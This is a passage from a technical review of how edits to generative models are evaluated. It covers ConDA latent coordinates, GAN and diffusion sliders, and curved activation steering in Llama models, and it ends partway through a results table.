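Monteiro and colleagues measured how much biased training data damages a classifier. They coloured images of digits so that colour depended on the digit in all but 1 per cent of cases. The classifier's accuracy on unbiased images fell from 99.2 to 90.7 per cent. Resampling the training data to make colour and digit independent raised it to 96.7 per cent. The ranking of the models changed only slightly, so a flawed classifier may still identify the better of two methods while getting the size of an effect wrong. Resampling works only if the data contain at least a few examples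 of every combination of colour and digit.

The same problem arises when a score has already been used to build the system or the test. *Controlla* (Murthy, Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) introduces a benchmark for editing emotions in which no reference person appears in both training and test images. The data were filtered with encoders related to CLIP and ImageBind, so the paper treats similarity scores from those two models as secondary. *UniSlider* has a comparable overlap because it spaces its images using DreamSim, a measure of perceived difference. The spacing step made changes 25 per cent more even by DreamSim, but 9 per cent more even by a second measure that the method did not use.

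### Controls for a coordinate edit

The simplest alternative to lifting is to copy the stored frame whose coordinates are closest to the requested point, and this copy serves as the control. If the bank contains many people, the copy will probably show the requested smile on someone else's face. If ConDA's edited face preserves the original identity no better than the copy does, the averaging and decoding have added nothing useful.

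Comparing the edit with random moves of the same length tests whether the chosen direction matters. With only three coordinates, the cosine between a random direction and any given one has an average absolute value of 0.5, so many random moves will include a good part of the intended change or its opposite. The evaluator should draw a few hundred random moves and report how often one increases the smile as much as the chosen move does. Equal steps in the coordinates can produce unequal steps in the full latent space, so the random and chosen moves should also shift the lifted latents by similar distances.

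Separating the latent from the label takes four decodings of the same face. The smile scores in this example are again invented:

| | Original label | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Original latent | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Lifted latent | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The complete edit raises the smile by 2.0. Changing only the label raises it by 1.6 and changing only the latent raises it by 0.4, so the latent coordinates contributed a fifth of the effect.

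The label-only control is a serious method in its own right. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines an image counterfactual as

$$\tilde x = f\bigl(f^{-1}(x,a),\,a'\bigr),$$

which means inverting the image under its old label and decoding the result under the new one. That takes no coordinates, path or latent bank. ConDA's extra steps are worth having only if they produce a stronger effect, less leakage or finer control than this formula does.

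### Why a grid of traversal images is weak evidence

Papers on editing usually show a grid in which each row is one subject and each column is a further step along a coordinate. Researchers choose the subjects, and often also the coordinate, its range and its name. A method that works on one face in ten will yield about ten good rows from 100 faces, more than enough to fill a figure.

Leakage is also hard to see in a grid. If the head turns by 1 degree per column, neighbouring images look alike, and the caption draws the reader's attention to the mouth. Sorting stored frames by smile strength would produce a convincing grid without any editing.

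A grid becomes more informative if the authors fix the range in advance, pick the subjects at random, include the failures and put the copy and label-only controls in adjacent rows. A plot of the measured smile against the requested smile for every test face shows more, especially with the other factors on the same axis. For the path itself, *FlowSlider* looks for detours using three consecutive images:

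$$\tilde\Delta = \frac{d(I_1,I_2)+d(I_2,I_3)-d(I_1,I_3)}{d(I_1,I_3)}.$$

The score is 0 if the middle image lies directly between the other two. If both steps have length 0.3 but the end images are only 0.4 apart, the score is 0.5. *FlowSlider* reports the worst value along the slider, so a single bad step counts. A steady turn of the head would still pass, because the formula measures only how direct the path is.

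## What experiments on images and recordings have shown

How well researchers can check an edit depends on the kind of edit. When they hide part of a video, they can compare the generated frames with the real ones. When they brighten a picture or shift an object, they can measure the change in the pixels. When they predict how the electric field in a patient's brain would look if treatment had worked, they have no real example to compare with. ConDA's experiments mostly concern hidden frames and patients, while most of the evidence on measurable changes comes from separate work on GANs and diffusion models.

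### Filling short gaps in a recording

The table compares the autoencoder's ceiling with the best scores that Sandilya and colleagues report for ConDA on the held-out video segments. Both are PSNR in decibels.

| Images | Frames removed | ConDA on hidden frames | Autoencoder alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder flow | 12 | 34.51 | 35.87 | 1.36 |
| Calcium imaging | 7 | 35.11 | 38.61 | 3.50 |
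| DISFA faces | 11 | 37.17 | 39.07 | 1.90 |

The squared pixel error was about 1.4 times the autoencoder's own error on the fluid images, 1.5 times on faces and 2.2 times on calcium imaging. ConDA's scores in the comparison with PCA and the β-VAE differ from these results by less than 1 dB. Calcium imaging lost the most quality even though its gap was the shortest, possibly because of microscope noise, which changes from frame to frame and so cannot be predicted from the neighbouring frames.

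These are the best-supported results in the paper, because every prediction can be compared with a real frame. But the gaps are so short that the test is easy if the latent bank holds the frames on both sides, as it presumably does. A gap of 12 frames covers only 0.4 per cent of an average fluid simulation.

It is hard to tell how much ConDA contributed without a score for copying the nearest stored frame. On the fluid images, ConDA's 34.51 dB would mean about 65 per cent less squared error than copying if copying scored 30 dB, but only 11 per cent less if copying scored 34 dB. PCA and the β-VAE both came within 2.1 dB of ConDA on every dataset, which suggests that much of the score comes from how little the picture changes during a gap.

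On faces, ConDA also gets some help from the hidden frames. Its sampler receives the label of the frame it has to produce. For the fluid and calcium videos, that label is a time or a frame number, which an editor would know anyway. For the faces, it is a set of twelve action-unit scores, which coders can assign only by looking at the frame. This doesn't favour ConDA over PCA or the β-VAE if all three used the same sampler, but it makes the face results a poor guide to how well ConDA would fill a gap where nobody knows the expression.

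Forecasting is harder because there are stored frames on only one side. Sandilya and colleagues predicted 11 future frames for one person in DISFA, using the spline, the second-order Taylor step and the LSTM. They show the predicted frames and describe them as close to the real ones, but give no scores. Eleven frames last about half a second, and a face often barely changes in that time, so repeating the last known frame might look just as good.

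### How much of the edit comes from the label

Sandilya and colleagues tested the target label on its own by moving it from one value to another while keeping the latent fixed. They compared the results with those of the spline, which also changes the latent. The table adds the two remaining combinations, for which the paper gives no scores.

| Latent | Label | Cylinder flow | Calcium imaging | DISFA faces |
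|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Changes | 29.44 | 31.53 | 32.29 |
| Changes along the spline | Changes | 35.70 | 38.58 | 38.99 |
| Changes along the spline | Fixed | – | – | – |
| Fixed | Fixed | – | – | – |

Changing only the label scored 6.3 to 7.1 dB lower, and the paper concludes that this is not a well-structured way to control the output. The drop does show that the latent matters. A fixed latent cannot follow a changing video, even when the sampler gets the right label for every frame.

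However, the spline has an advantage because its score probably measures reconstruction, whereas the label-only method has to produce frames whose latents it never receives. A straight line through ConDA's coordinates doesn't receive those latents either. It scored 28.27 dB on the fluid images, 1.17 dB below changing only the label, but it was ahead by 1.39 dB on calcium imaging and by 0.79 dB on faces. So when neither method had the target's latent, changing only the label did about as well as an edit that used the coordinates.

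The reverse test would change the latent and keep the original label. The closest experiment in the paper is the locality test, but it uses random moves rather than moves toward a smile, and nobody scored the smile afterwards.

The test with both held fixed uses the unedited frame, so it takes the least computation. If that frame scored about 29 dB on the fluid images, changing the label would have contributed almost nothing to the 29.44 dB. If it scored 25 dB, changing the label would have removed more than half of the squared error.

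### From non-responder to responder

ConDA's most ambitious edit takes the simulated electric field of a patient whose depression did not respond to brain stimulation and moves it towards the pattern typical of responders. A colour map shows where the field would have to become stronger or weaker, and the paper suggests using such maps to choose where to aim the stimulation coil for each patient.

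This only makes sense if the coordinates separate responders from non-responders. To test that, the team trained support vector machines, classifiers that look for a boundary between two groups. With a curved boundary, the F1 score was 0.63 in ConDA's coordinates and 0.30 in the full latent space. Accuracy in the coordinates was 0.66, which is lower than the 0.73 a classifier would get by calling every patient a non-responder, since 80 of the 110 patients with outcome scores were non-responders.

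The F1 score is also hard to interpret. Suppose the figures describe all 110 patients, each counted equally. An accuracy of 0.66 then means about 37 errors. Even if the classifier found all 30 responders and every error was a false alarm, its F1 for responders would be

$$\frac{2\times 30}{2\times 30+37}\approx 0.62.$$

The reported 0.63 must therefore come from a test group with a different mix of patients, or be an average over the two classes. An average weighted by class size can make a useless classifier look good. For example, labelling every patient a non-responder would give a weighted F1 of 0.61.

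The paper describes a final test on 10 held-out patients. If that group was evenly split, an accuracy of 0.66 would be better than chance, but only by about one standard error (0.15). The gain over the full latent space may also simply reflect less overfitting, since a classifier trained on about 100 patients overfits more easily with 4,096 inputs than with three. Training the same classifier on the first three principal components would show whether contrastive training helped or whether any short summary would have worked as well.

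Sandilya and colleagues ran a similar test on the fluid simulations, where the classifier had to separate steady from unsteady flow at a Reynolds number of 65. The true class of each simulation is known, but none has a Reynolds number between 40 and 100, so good performance on them is weak evidence of good performance near the boundary.

Even a reliable classifier would not validate the edited fields. The paper reports no patient who received stimulation based on one, and no attempt to reproduce one in simulation. Reproducing one could be difficult because the edit keeps the coil angle at 90 degrees, and the field in the simulator also depends on the patient's head and the coil's position. A clinician cannot change the head, so a responder-like field is useful only if some coil setting would produce it in that patient, and the edit doesn't identify such a setting.

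The simulator could be used to search directly for a field like the responders'. Building a model of one patient's head takes about three hours, and simulating all 36 coil angles in the dataset would then take less than four more hours, at about six minutes each. ConDA's coordinates could rank the resulting fields by how closely they resemble the responders', and all of them would be physically possible. This would not show whether the field pattern causes the response, since responders may differ from non-responders in other ways that also affect the field.

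The paper counts patients as responders if their score on a standard depression scale changed by 50 per cent or less, and as non-responders if it changed by more. Clinicians usually define response as a fall of at least 50 per cent. This is probably a slip in the text, but it is worth checking before reusing the method, because swapping the groups would reverse the direction of every edit.

### Neural firing during reaches

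In the monkey-reaching experiment, a diffusion model learned to generate compressed neural firing from hand velocity, and ConDA learned coordinates from the inverted latents. The correlation between the model's mean firing rates and the recorded ones was 0.95.

A high correlation here means that neurons that fired a lot in the recording also fired a lot in the model's output. This is a weak test of control because it compares firing rates averaged over time. If three neurons fire at 2, 10 and 40 spikes per second on average, a model that matches those averages but gets the timing wrong would have a correlation of 1, even if the firing had no relation to the movement of the arm. A model that doubled every rate would also have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale.

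Sandilya and colleagues also compared how well two-dimensional ConDA and PCA coordinates matched the hand's two-dimensional velocity. ConDA did better on every measure, including Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after shifting, rotating and rescaling one shape to fit another. ConDA was likely to have an advantage because it had trained on hand velocity as its label, while PCA had no labels. If ConDA's encoder also received that label as an input, it could have passed the velocity through to the coordinates.

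One could test editing by requesting a reach in a new direction, generating the firing, and decoding the direction from it with a separate model trained on real recordings. The dataset pairs recorded firing with measured movement, so it has the data needed for this test.

### Moving a GAN beyond its training images

Early work on GANs had an advantage that ConDA's faces and patients lack, because a computer can make a correct example of some edits. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, used ordinary image operations such as zooming, shifting and recolouring as targets. For each operation they looked for a direction $w$ in the latent space that has the same effect:

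$$w^* = \arg\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(G(z+\alpha w),\,\mathrm{edit}(G(z),\alpha)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $z$ a latent, $\alpha$ the size of the edit and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the difference between two images. The method needs no labels. In a GAN trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, straight directions worked as well as curved paths computed by a neural network, at least for these simple operations.

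An object detector measured the position and size of the main object in the generated images. Before editing, the object was centred in most images, and shifting could move its most common position to between 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. Past a vertical shift of about 150 pixels, FID rose sharply and the images became unrealistic. Zooming in on a Persian cat failed differently, because the cat stopped growing. Rotating a pizza did not work at all.

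Jahanian and colleagues found that, in general, how far an edit could move a factor depended on how much that factor varied in the training photographs. The same colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, because photographs show sports cars in many colours and nearly all fire engines are red. It also recoloured a jellyfish but not a goldfinch. They extended the range of edits by adding transformed copies of the training images and training the generator together with the direction.

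The available data limit ConDA's edits in two ways. Its diffusion model, like a GAN, was trained on only certain states, and its lift can return only averages of stored latents. A good edit therefore needs both a bank with relevant examples and a diffusion model that can decode them. An editor could test both directly on the fluid data by requesting a flow at a Reynolds number of 70, in the gap between the simulated groups, and comparing the result with a new simulation at 70.

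Some of the GAN edits also changed more than the user requested. Making a picture brighter sometimes turned night into day, and brightening an erupting volcano made it dormant. Such changes keep the scene consistent, since a bright sky goes with daytime, but a user who wanted only a brighter picture would count them as leakage.

Precise control requires knowing how far to move. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, fitted a function $g$ that predicts a factor $t$, such as an object's horizontal position, from the latent's position along a direction $u$:

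$$t = g(\langle z,u\rangle).$$

Suppose objects in the data are equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, while the latent $s$ is a standard Gaussian. The object's position is then $g(s)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{erf}(s/\sqrt2)$. Moving $s$ from 0 to 1 shifts the object by 0.34, but moving it from 1 to 2 shifts it by 0.14, so equal steps away from zero move the object less and less. Inverting $g$ gives the step needed to reach any requested position.

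Plumerault and colleagues measured an object's position in a generated photograph as the centre of the most eye-catching pixels, and its size as the number of those pixels. They could control both fairly precisely for ten categories of object. They built their directions from paths that followed a transformed image step by step, and discarded the tenth of the latents with the worst reconstruction. The results therefore cover edits the generator can make, which may not include every edit a user wants.

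### Sliders in diffusion models

Sliders apply the same idea to diffusion models and to factors such as age, style and lighting. *SliderSpace* (2025) finds several directions at once from a single text prompt by breaking down the range of images a model produces for it. Its experiments cover splitting a concept into parts, exploring artistic styles and making outputs more varied. They show that the method can find many different directions without a person naming each one. Other studies have tested more directly whether a direction changes one factor by a requested amount.

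Chen, Wei and Yin (2026), in *Measured Sliders*, define each control by a formula on the pixels. For lighting direction, the formula is the average brightness of the right half of the image minus that of the left half. A small set of added weights learns to change this number by a requested amount while keeping five others, such as contrast and saturation, where they were. For a slider that targets measurement $k$, the effect and the drift are

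$$e_k=\frac{\Delta_k}{s_k},\qquad d_k=\max_{j\neq k}\frac{\Delta_j}{s_j}.$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is how much measurement $j$ changes over the slider's full range, and $s_j$ is how much it varies across ordinary images. Drift is a form of leakage, and selectivity is the average effect divided by the average drift. The table gives the results for lighting direction on 553 prompts with SDXL, a text-to-image model. The last column gives the share of prompts for which lighting followed the slider in order or nearly in order.

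| Method | Effect | Drift | Selectivity | In order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.039 | 0.085 | 0.45 | 33.5% |
| Attribute Control | 0.106 | 0.214 | 0.50 | 18.4% |
| FreeSliders | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.50 | 26.2% |
| Text Slider | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.54 | 21.3% |
| Series of prompts | 0.204 | 0.363 | 0.56 | – |
| Measured Sliders | 0.153 | 0.087 | 1.76 | 98.9% |

With every earlier method, some other property changed about twice as much as lighting direction did. These sliders may hardly control lighting at all, which is a simpler explanation than severe leakage and fits the figures. Drift is the largest of five changes, while effect is the change in lighting alone. If all six measurements changed by independent, normally distributed amounts of the same typical size, selectivity would be about 0.51 by chance. The four earlier sliders in the table score between 0.45 and 0.54. Across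 prompts, their average rank correlation between slider position and lighting lay between −0.11 and 0.12, so the light moved the wrong way about as often as the right way.

Measured Sliders clearly does better, but it was trained to optimise a close approximation of the measurement used to grade it. The other sliders learned from text or image features, which may not represent "light from the right" as a difference in brightness between two halves. A fairer comparison would add a measure that none of the methods trained on, such as people's judgements of where the light comes from.

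The results also depend on the model. The FreeSliders method of Ezra and colleagues ordered lighting correctly for 98.2 per cent of prompts on FLUX.1-dev, a newer text-to-image model, compared with 26.2 per cent on SDXL. A slider that fails on one model can work well on another, so a test of ConDA on laboratory data is weak evidence of how it would perform with a general image model.

Even in the best case, changing one property also changed others. A single set of weights that controlled five properties, including brightness and contrast, had an average selectivity of 2.59, so the most affected other property still moved about 39 per cent as far as the target. When Chen, Wei and Yin moved two sliders at once, both properties changed in the requested direction in 96.7 per cent of cases, and with three sliders all of them did in 86.1 per cent. Chance would give 25 and 12.5 per cent. These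 figures measure only direction, so a property that moved a tenth as far as requested would still count as a success.

Simple formulas also miss most of what people notice in a picture. In one example from *CompSlider* (2025), raising the age slider in Concept Sliders also gave a man on a street a hat. A hat might barely change the overall brightness or contrast, so the measured drift could stay low. *CompSlider* uses selected images to support its claim that its own age and smile sliders are smoother and better at keeping the person's identity.

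A slider can also change an image smoothly but make the wrong edit. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks landmarks on the face and measures how closely their movement follows a straight line as the slider advances. Its $R^2$ was 0.973, against 0.966 and 0.962 for two earlier methods. All three are nearly linear, so the differences matter little. A slider meant to move the mouth could also score close to 1 if it turned the head at a steady rate and left the mouth still.

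An edit can also fail by having no effect. *AttriCtrl* (2025) compares the requested strength of an attribute with the strength measured in the output. For detail and realism, most of the methods it tested produced nearly identical images at every setting. Brightness and safety responded more to prompts, but in jumps rather than gradually.

How much an edit should preserve depends on the factor being changed. As Ezra and colleagues note, turning a person into a demon has to change some of what makes the person recognisable, while an age slider should preserve identity. Emotion is closer to age, and Murthy and colleagues built Controlla to change a face's emotion while preserving its identity. It learns one code for identity and another for emotion, then moves the emotion code along a graph that links similar emotions while keeping the identity code fixed.

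Murthy and colleagues' benchmark has 42,469 samples, grouped by the person whose identity the edit should preserve. Only 7,290 of the 26,241 groups show the same person with more than one emotion. The other 72 per cent have no real picture of the target, so the evaluation relies on emotion accuracy, face-recognition similarity and human preference. Murthy and colleagues report gains in both control and identity preservation over existing methods.

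They also score how smoothly the emotion code moves and how well it separates from the identity code. Like ConDA's trajectory error, these scores measure the internal codes, and the training objective directly rewards related properties. Neither score uses the image, so a model could do well on both while the decoded face hardly changed.

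## Editing along curves inside a language model and a world model

ConDA edits the noise that a diffusion model starts from, but it is also possible to edit the values inside a network while it runs. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, an activation has 4,096 numbers. The last token's activation after the final layer determines how likely each possible next token is. Steering changes an activation partway through the layers and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation.

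The usual method is linear steering, which adds a multiple of one fixed vector $v$ to an activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes a prominent way to compute $v$, Contrastive Activation Addition, which subtracts activations for unwanted behaviour from activations for wanted behaviour. One vector is enough if the property being edited varies along a straight line. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* predicts that such vectors will have no effect or make the model incoherent when the property has a more complicated shape.

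### A curve through seven averages

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a curve with steering along a straight line. In the simplest task, Llama answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Seven starting days and seven step sizes give 49 questions, seven for each correct answer.

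The team records the last token's activation after layer 28 for every question and uses PCA to reduce the 4,096 numbers to 64 components. They average the activations of the seven questions whose answer is Monday, then do the same for each other day. The seven averages form a rough circle in the order of the week. A cubic spline connects them in a closed loop that passes exactly through each one.

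One coordinate is enough to locate a point on the curve. For weekdays and months, it is the angle around the circle formed by the first two components. For letters and ages, which run from a first value to a last one, it is the position in the sequence. An edit moves this coordinate in equal steps from the starting answer to the target answer.

The spline also does the lifting. For a coordinate $u$ it returns 64 numbers, $s(u)$, and the edited activation is

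$$h' = h + V\bigl(s(u) - V^{\top}(h-m)\bigr).$$

The columns of $V$ are the 64 components and $m$ is the average activation that PCA subtracts. The formula replaces the activation's part along these components with the point on the curve and leaves the rest unchanged. It uses no neighbours, so a small step in the coordinate can't cause the jumps that nearest-neighbour lifting allows.

The formula partly avoids the problem of Anna and Ben, whose details blend when their latents share the same coordinates. The edit keeps whatever a question contributes outside the 64 components, but replaces what it contributes inside them with an average over all questions that have the same answer.

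### Curved paths against straight ones

Wurgaft and colleagues ran four tasks on Llama 3.1 8B: weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet, and ages from 10 to 100. For each of up to 50 pairs of answers per task, they placed 50 points along the curved path and 50 along the straight one. They inserted each point into 16 randomly chosen questions and recorded the probability of each possible answer, plus the total probability of all other tokens.

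Along the curve, the most likely day moved through the week in order. On the straight path it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the team calls "teleportation". If the days were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.22 from the farthest day, so no day would stand out. Halfway along the curve, Tuesday and Wednesday would be 0.45 away and every other day at least 1.25.

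To put a number on this, the team compared each edited answer with the model's ordinary ones. They averaged the output probabilities for each correct answer and fitted a second curve through the square roots of those averages. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$D(p,q) = -\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i},$$

which is 0 when they match. Each path's score adds up the distances from its 50 points to the curve of ordinary answers, so lower is better. The last two columns of the table convert the scores into a typical overlap per point, where 1 is a perfect match.

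| Task | Possible answers | Score, curved | Score, straight | Overlap, curved | Overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 12 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 24 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 91 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The curved path scored 2.6 to 3.0 times lower than the straight path on every task. But on weekdays and months, even the straight path was close to ordinary answers at most points. A half-and-half mixture of Monday and Friday is 0.35 from a confident "Monday", so a total of 0.93 over 50 points allows fewer than three such mixtures. Straight steering in these tasks mostly gives one normal answer, then switches abruptly to another.

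The curved edit replaces only 64 components, while the straight edit replaces the entire activation, including whatever the question contributed to the other directions. Some of the straight path's extra distance could come from losing that contribution rather than from the path's shape. A straight edit within the same 64 components would isolate the effect of the curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that distances along the activation curve match distances along the curve of answers, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. The highest correlations are less remarkable than they look, because along any curve that passes through the ages in order at fairly even intervals, the distance between two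 ages is roughly proportional to the number of years between them. Distances along two such curves would therefore correlate strongly even if the curves were unrelated.

### From ordinary answers back to the curve

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues picked 20 evenly spaced points along the curve of ordinary answers between, say, Thursday and Sunday, and searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce those 20 answers. The search started from a straight line, could change only the first 32 of the 64 components, and did not use the spline through the activations.

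The recovered paths bent towards the spline. This suggests that the curve has a special role, because many different activations can produce the same answer and the search could have settled on another path. The team measured the match with $R^2$, which is 1 when every recovered point lies on the spline.

| Task | Recovered path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
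| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The ages result is much weaker than the others. The score also does not measure movement outside the few directions the spline spans, so a recovered path could move in other directions without lowering its score.

On every task except weekdays, the search included a small penalty that kept the length of the activation vector close to a linear interpolation between the lengths at the two ends. A straight line between two points on a circle passes inside it, so this penalty pushes the path outwards and may add to the bend. The weekday result is therefore the best evidence that the curve fits the model's answers better than a straight line does.

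### Moving one factor and not the other

The day of the week is a single factor, so moving along the loop can't show whether editing one factor also changes another. To test this, Wurgaft and colleagues used a task from earlier work by Park and colleagues. They assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, then gave Llama a list of 2,048 words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. After reading enough of the list, the model learns to predict that the next word will come from an adjacent square, and its activations form a similar grid.

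The team fitted a smooth sheet, with row and column as its coordinates, through the average activation for each square of the grid. Changing the row coordinate moved the model's predictions up or down within a column, and changing the column coordinate moved them sideways within a row. Along straight paths, the predictions again jumped between the end points. The same held on a larger 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder.

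This tests leakage more cleanly than most experiments on faces because the true grid is known. However, the results are plots averaged over five prompts, with no number for how far the column drifts when the row changes. The experiment shows that Llama responds to rows and columns separately. It doesn't show that a method could have found them on its own, because the team used the true rows and columns as the sheet's coordinates.

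Wurgaft and colleagues also experimented with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which is less certain when asked for the day 16 to 20 days after Monday than when asked for the day after tomorrow. When they grouped the questions by the size of the step, the averages formed a stack of circles, one for each group. Steering around a circle moved the answer through the days in order, and the circles for larger steps gave less certain answers. Moving between circles could therefore change the model's confidence without changing its answer.

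### A car in a valley

To test the idea on images, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small *world model*, a network that predicts what happens next in an environment. They used Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The model takes a 128 × 128 pixel frame and an action (push left, do nothing or push right) and predicts the next frame. Its encoder compresses each frame to 64 numbers, which a recurrent network combines with the action and its memory of earlier frames.

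The team collected encoder activations from 100 simulated runs, averaged them by car position and fitted a spline through the averages. The spline nearly closes into a loop because frames with the car at the left wall and frames with it near the goal get similar activations. The team then moved an activation in 20 steps from position −0.40, near the valley floor, to 0.40, near the goal. When the activation followed the spline, the decoded frames showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. When it followed a straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguously placed, then jumped to the end position.

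The paper also gives numbers for this experiment, but most of them don't test the model's output. Its probability for each position comes from a formula,

$$p_b(v) \propto \exp\bigl(-\lVert v-\mu_b\rVert/\tau\bigr),$$

where $v$ is the activation, $\mu_b$ is the point on the spline for position $b$, and $\tau$ is 0.5. An activation on the spline is close to one $\mu_b$, so the formula gives it a concentrated distribution whatever the decoder would draw. The reverse test has the same weakness here. Recovered paths were on average 0.29 from the spline, compared with 2.22 for straight lines, but the target probabilities encode the distances to 128 points on the spline. With that much information, the search could work out the right activation almost by geometry alone.

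The decoded frames are therefore the only independent check, and the paper shows them for only one path. Locating the car's pixels in each frame and plotting the car's position against the requested one would make this check quantitative.

The decoder outputs only the change from the current frame, and the model adds that change to the frame. The paper also doesn't explain which frame the edited change is added to. If the current frame shows the car at −0.40 and the edited activation corresponds to 0.40, adding the change could leave the original car in the picture.

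In Goodfire's public interactive demonstration of the experiment, each displayed frame is a blend of the 20 nearest real frames. There are no similar real frames on the straight path, so the blend there is blurry even if the model's own decoder would have drawn a sharp car. The demonstration therefore shows where the real examples are, but it isn't evidence of what the model draws.

### What the experiments leave out

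Every task used a concept whose structure the researchers already knew. They had to know which questions have the answer "Wednesday" and whether the answers form a line or a loop. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear whether the method would extend to refusal, flattery or persuasion, which have no obvious list of values to average over.

The team also measured only next-token probabilities and never asked the model to write a paragraph while steering it. They edited layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where one would expect activations to resemble the upcoming answer. A curve fitted in an early layer would be a harder test.

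"Natural" here means similar to what the model usually outputs on the same questions, including its usual mistakes. The score also doesn't measure whether the edit reached its target, so a weak edit can score as well as a good one. Leaving the activation alone would score close to zero, just as an unedited image does best on several image-editing tests. The plots show that the curved edits in these experiments did change the answers.

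In the demonstration that accompanies Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the curved edit goes from Monday to Friday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Going backwards through Sunday and Saturday would be one step shorter. Both routes stay on the curve, so anyone who cares which days come in between has to choose the direction.

### Learning the metric instead of drawing the curve

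Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to remove the need for labelled averages and a known order. They train a small encoder $\varphi$ on about 1,000 activations per task so that distances between its outputs match the differences between the model's answers. Two activations that lead to the same answer should end up in the same place, however different they look. The encoder's Jacobian $J$ then gives a pullback metric, and a search finds the path that is shortest under it:

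$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{k}\sqrt{\lVert J(\pi_k)\,\Delta_k\rVert^2 + \varepsilon\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta_k = \pi_{k+1}-\pi_k.$$

The points $\pi_k$ make up the path, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ penalizes steps that leave the answer unchanged. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven day names, but not a label for each question.

The team ran it on the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, alongside their own versions of the spline and the straight line. The table gives the distance from ordinary answers, where lower is better. The values are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues.

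| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.1014 | 0.1116 | 0.0261 | 0.1882 |
| Spline | 0.1011 | 0.1152 | 0.0232 | 0.2076 |
| Learned metric | 0.0085 | 0.0456 | 0.0352 | 0.5308 |

The learned metric did best on the two tasks with few possible answers and worst on the other two, letters and ages. It was also better at reaching the target. On weekdays, the target day was the most likely answer at the end of the learned metric's path for 76 per cent of pairs, compared with 29 per cent for the other two methods. Oozeer and colleagues think those methods scored well on letters and ages partly because they barely affected the model, so its answers stayed ordinary.

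The spline's large advantage over the straight line disappeared in this test, where both edits changed the same 64 components. That makes it the fairer comparison of the two paths, but it is hard to interpret because neither edit steered well. On weekdays, a day of the week was the most likely next token at only about 4 to 5 per cent of points on either path. On months and ages, where both always reached the target, the straight line scored slightly better. The result doesn't refute Wurgaft and colleagues, who used the base model, but nobody has yet shown the advantage they reported when both edits change the same components.

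The learned metric had its own advantage because it replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. They also trained encoders restricted to the 64 components, and the resulting edits scored no better than the straight line in any of the 22 combinations of task and setting they ran. This suggests that much of the learned metric's improvement over the straight line came from replacing the whole activation.

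Another result suggests the same thing. In the weekdays experiment, the team computed the exact metric by differentiating through the model's last layers. The resulting paths differed from the encoder's by an average of 0.2 per cent of the distance between the end points. The team takes this as evidence that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact metric. But both searches started from the same straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither moved far from it. A control using a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would distinguish the two explanations, and the paper lists it as future work.

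### Curveball steering

A partly overlapping team tested curved steering on behaviour and tone. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, get their coordinates from kernel PCA, which applies PCA to products and powers of the original numbers and can therefore follow a curve. They find the direction $\hat z$ between the average coordinates of two classes, such as neutral and rude replies, and move each new activation along it. If $\phi$ gives the coordinates and $\phi^{-1}$ is an approximate way back, the edited activation is

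$$h' = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\phi(h)+\alpha\hat z\bigr) + \bigl[h-\phi^{-1}(\phi(h))\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the part of the activation lost in mapping it to the coordinates and back. Adding it back makes an edit of strength zero return the original activation exactly. ConDA's lift has no such term. An editor could add the difference between a frame's true latent and its lifted version, but the norm of the sum would need the same checks as that of any other latent.

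Raval and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. In the first four rows of the table, the score is the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the target answer to a two-option question. In the last four rows, the score is the change in the tone of free-form replies, which another language model rated from 0 to 100.

| Target | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
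|---|---|---|---|---|
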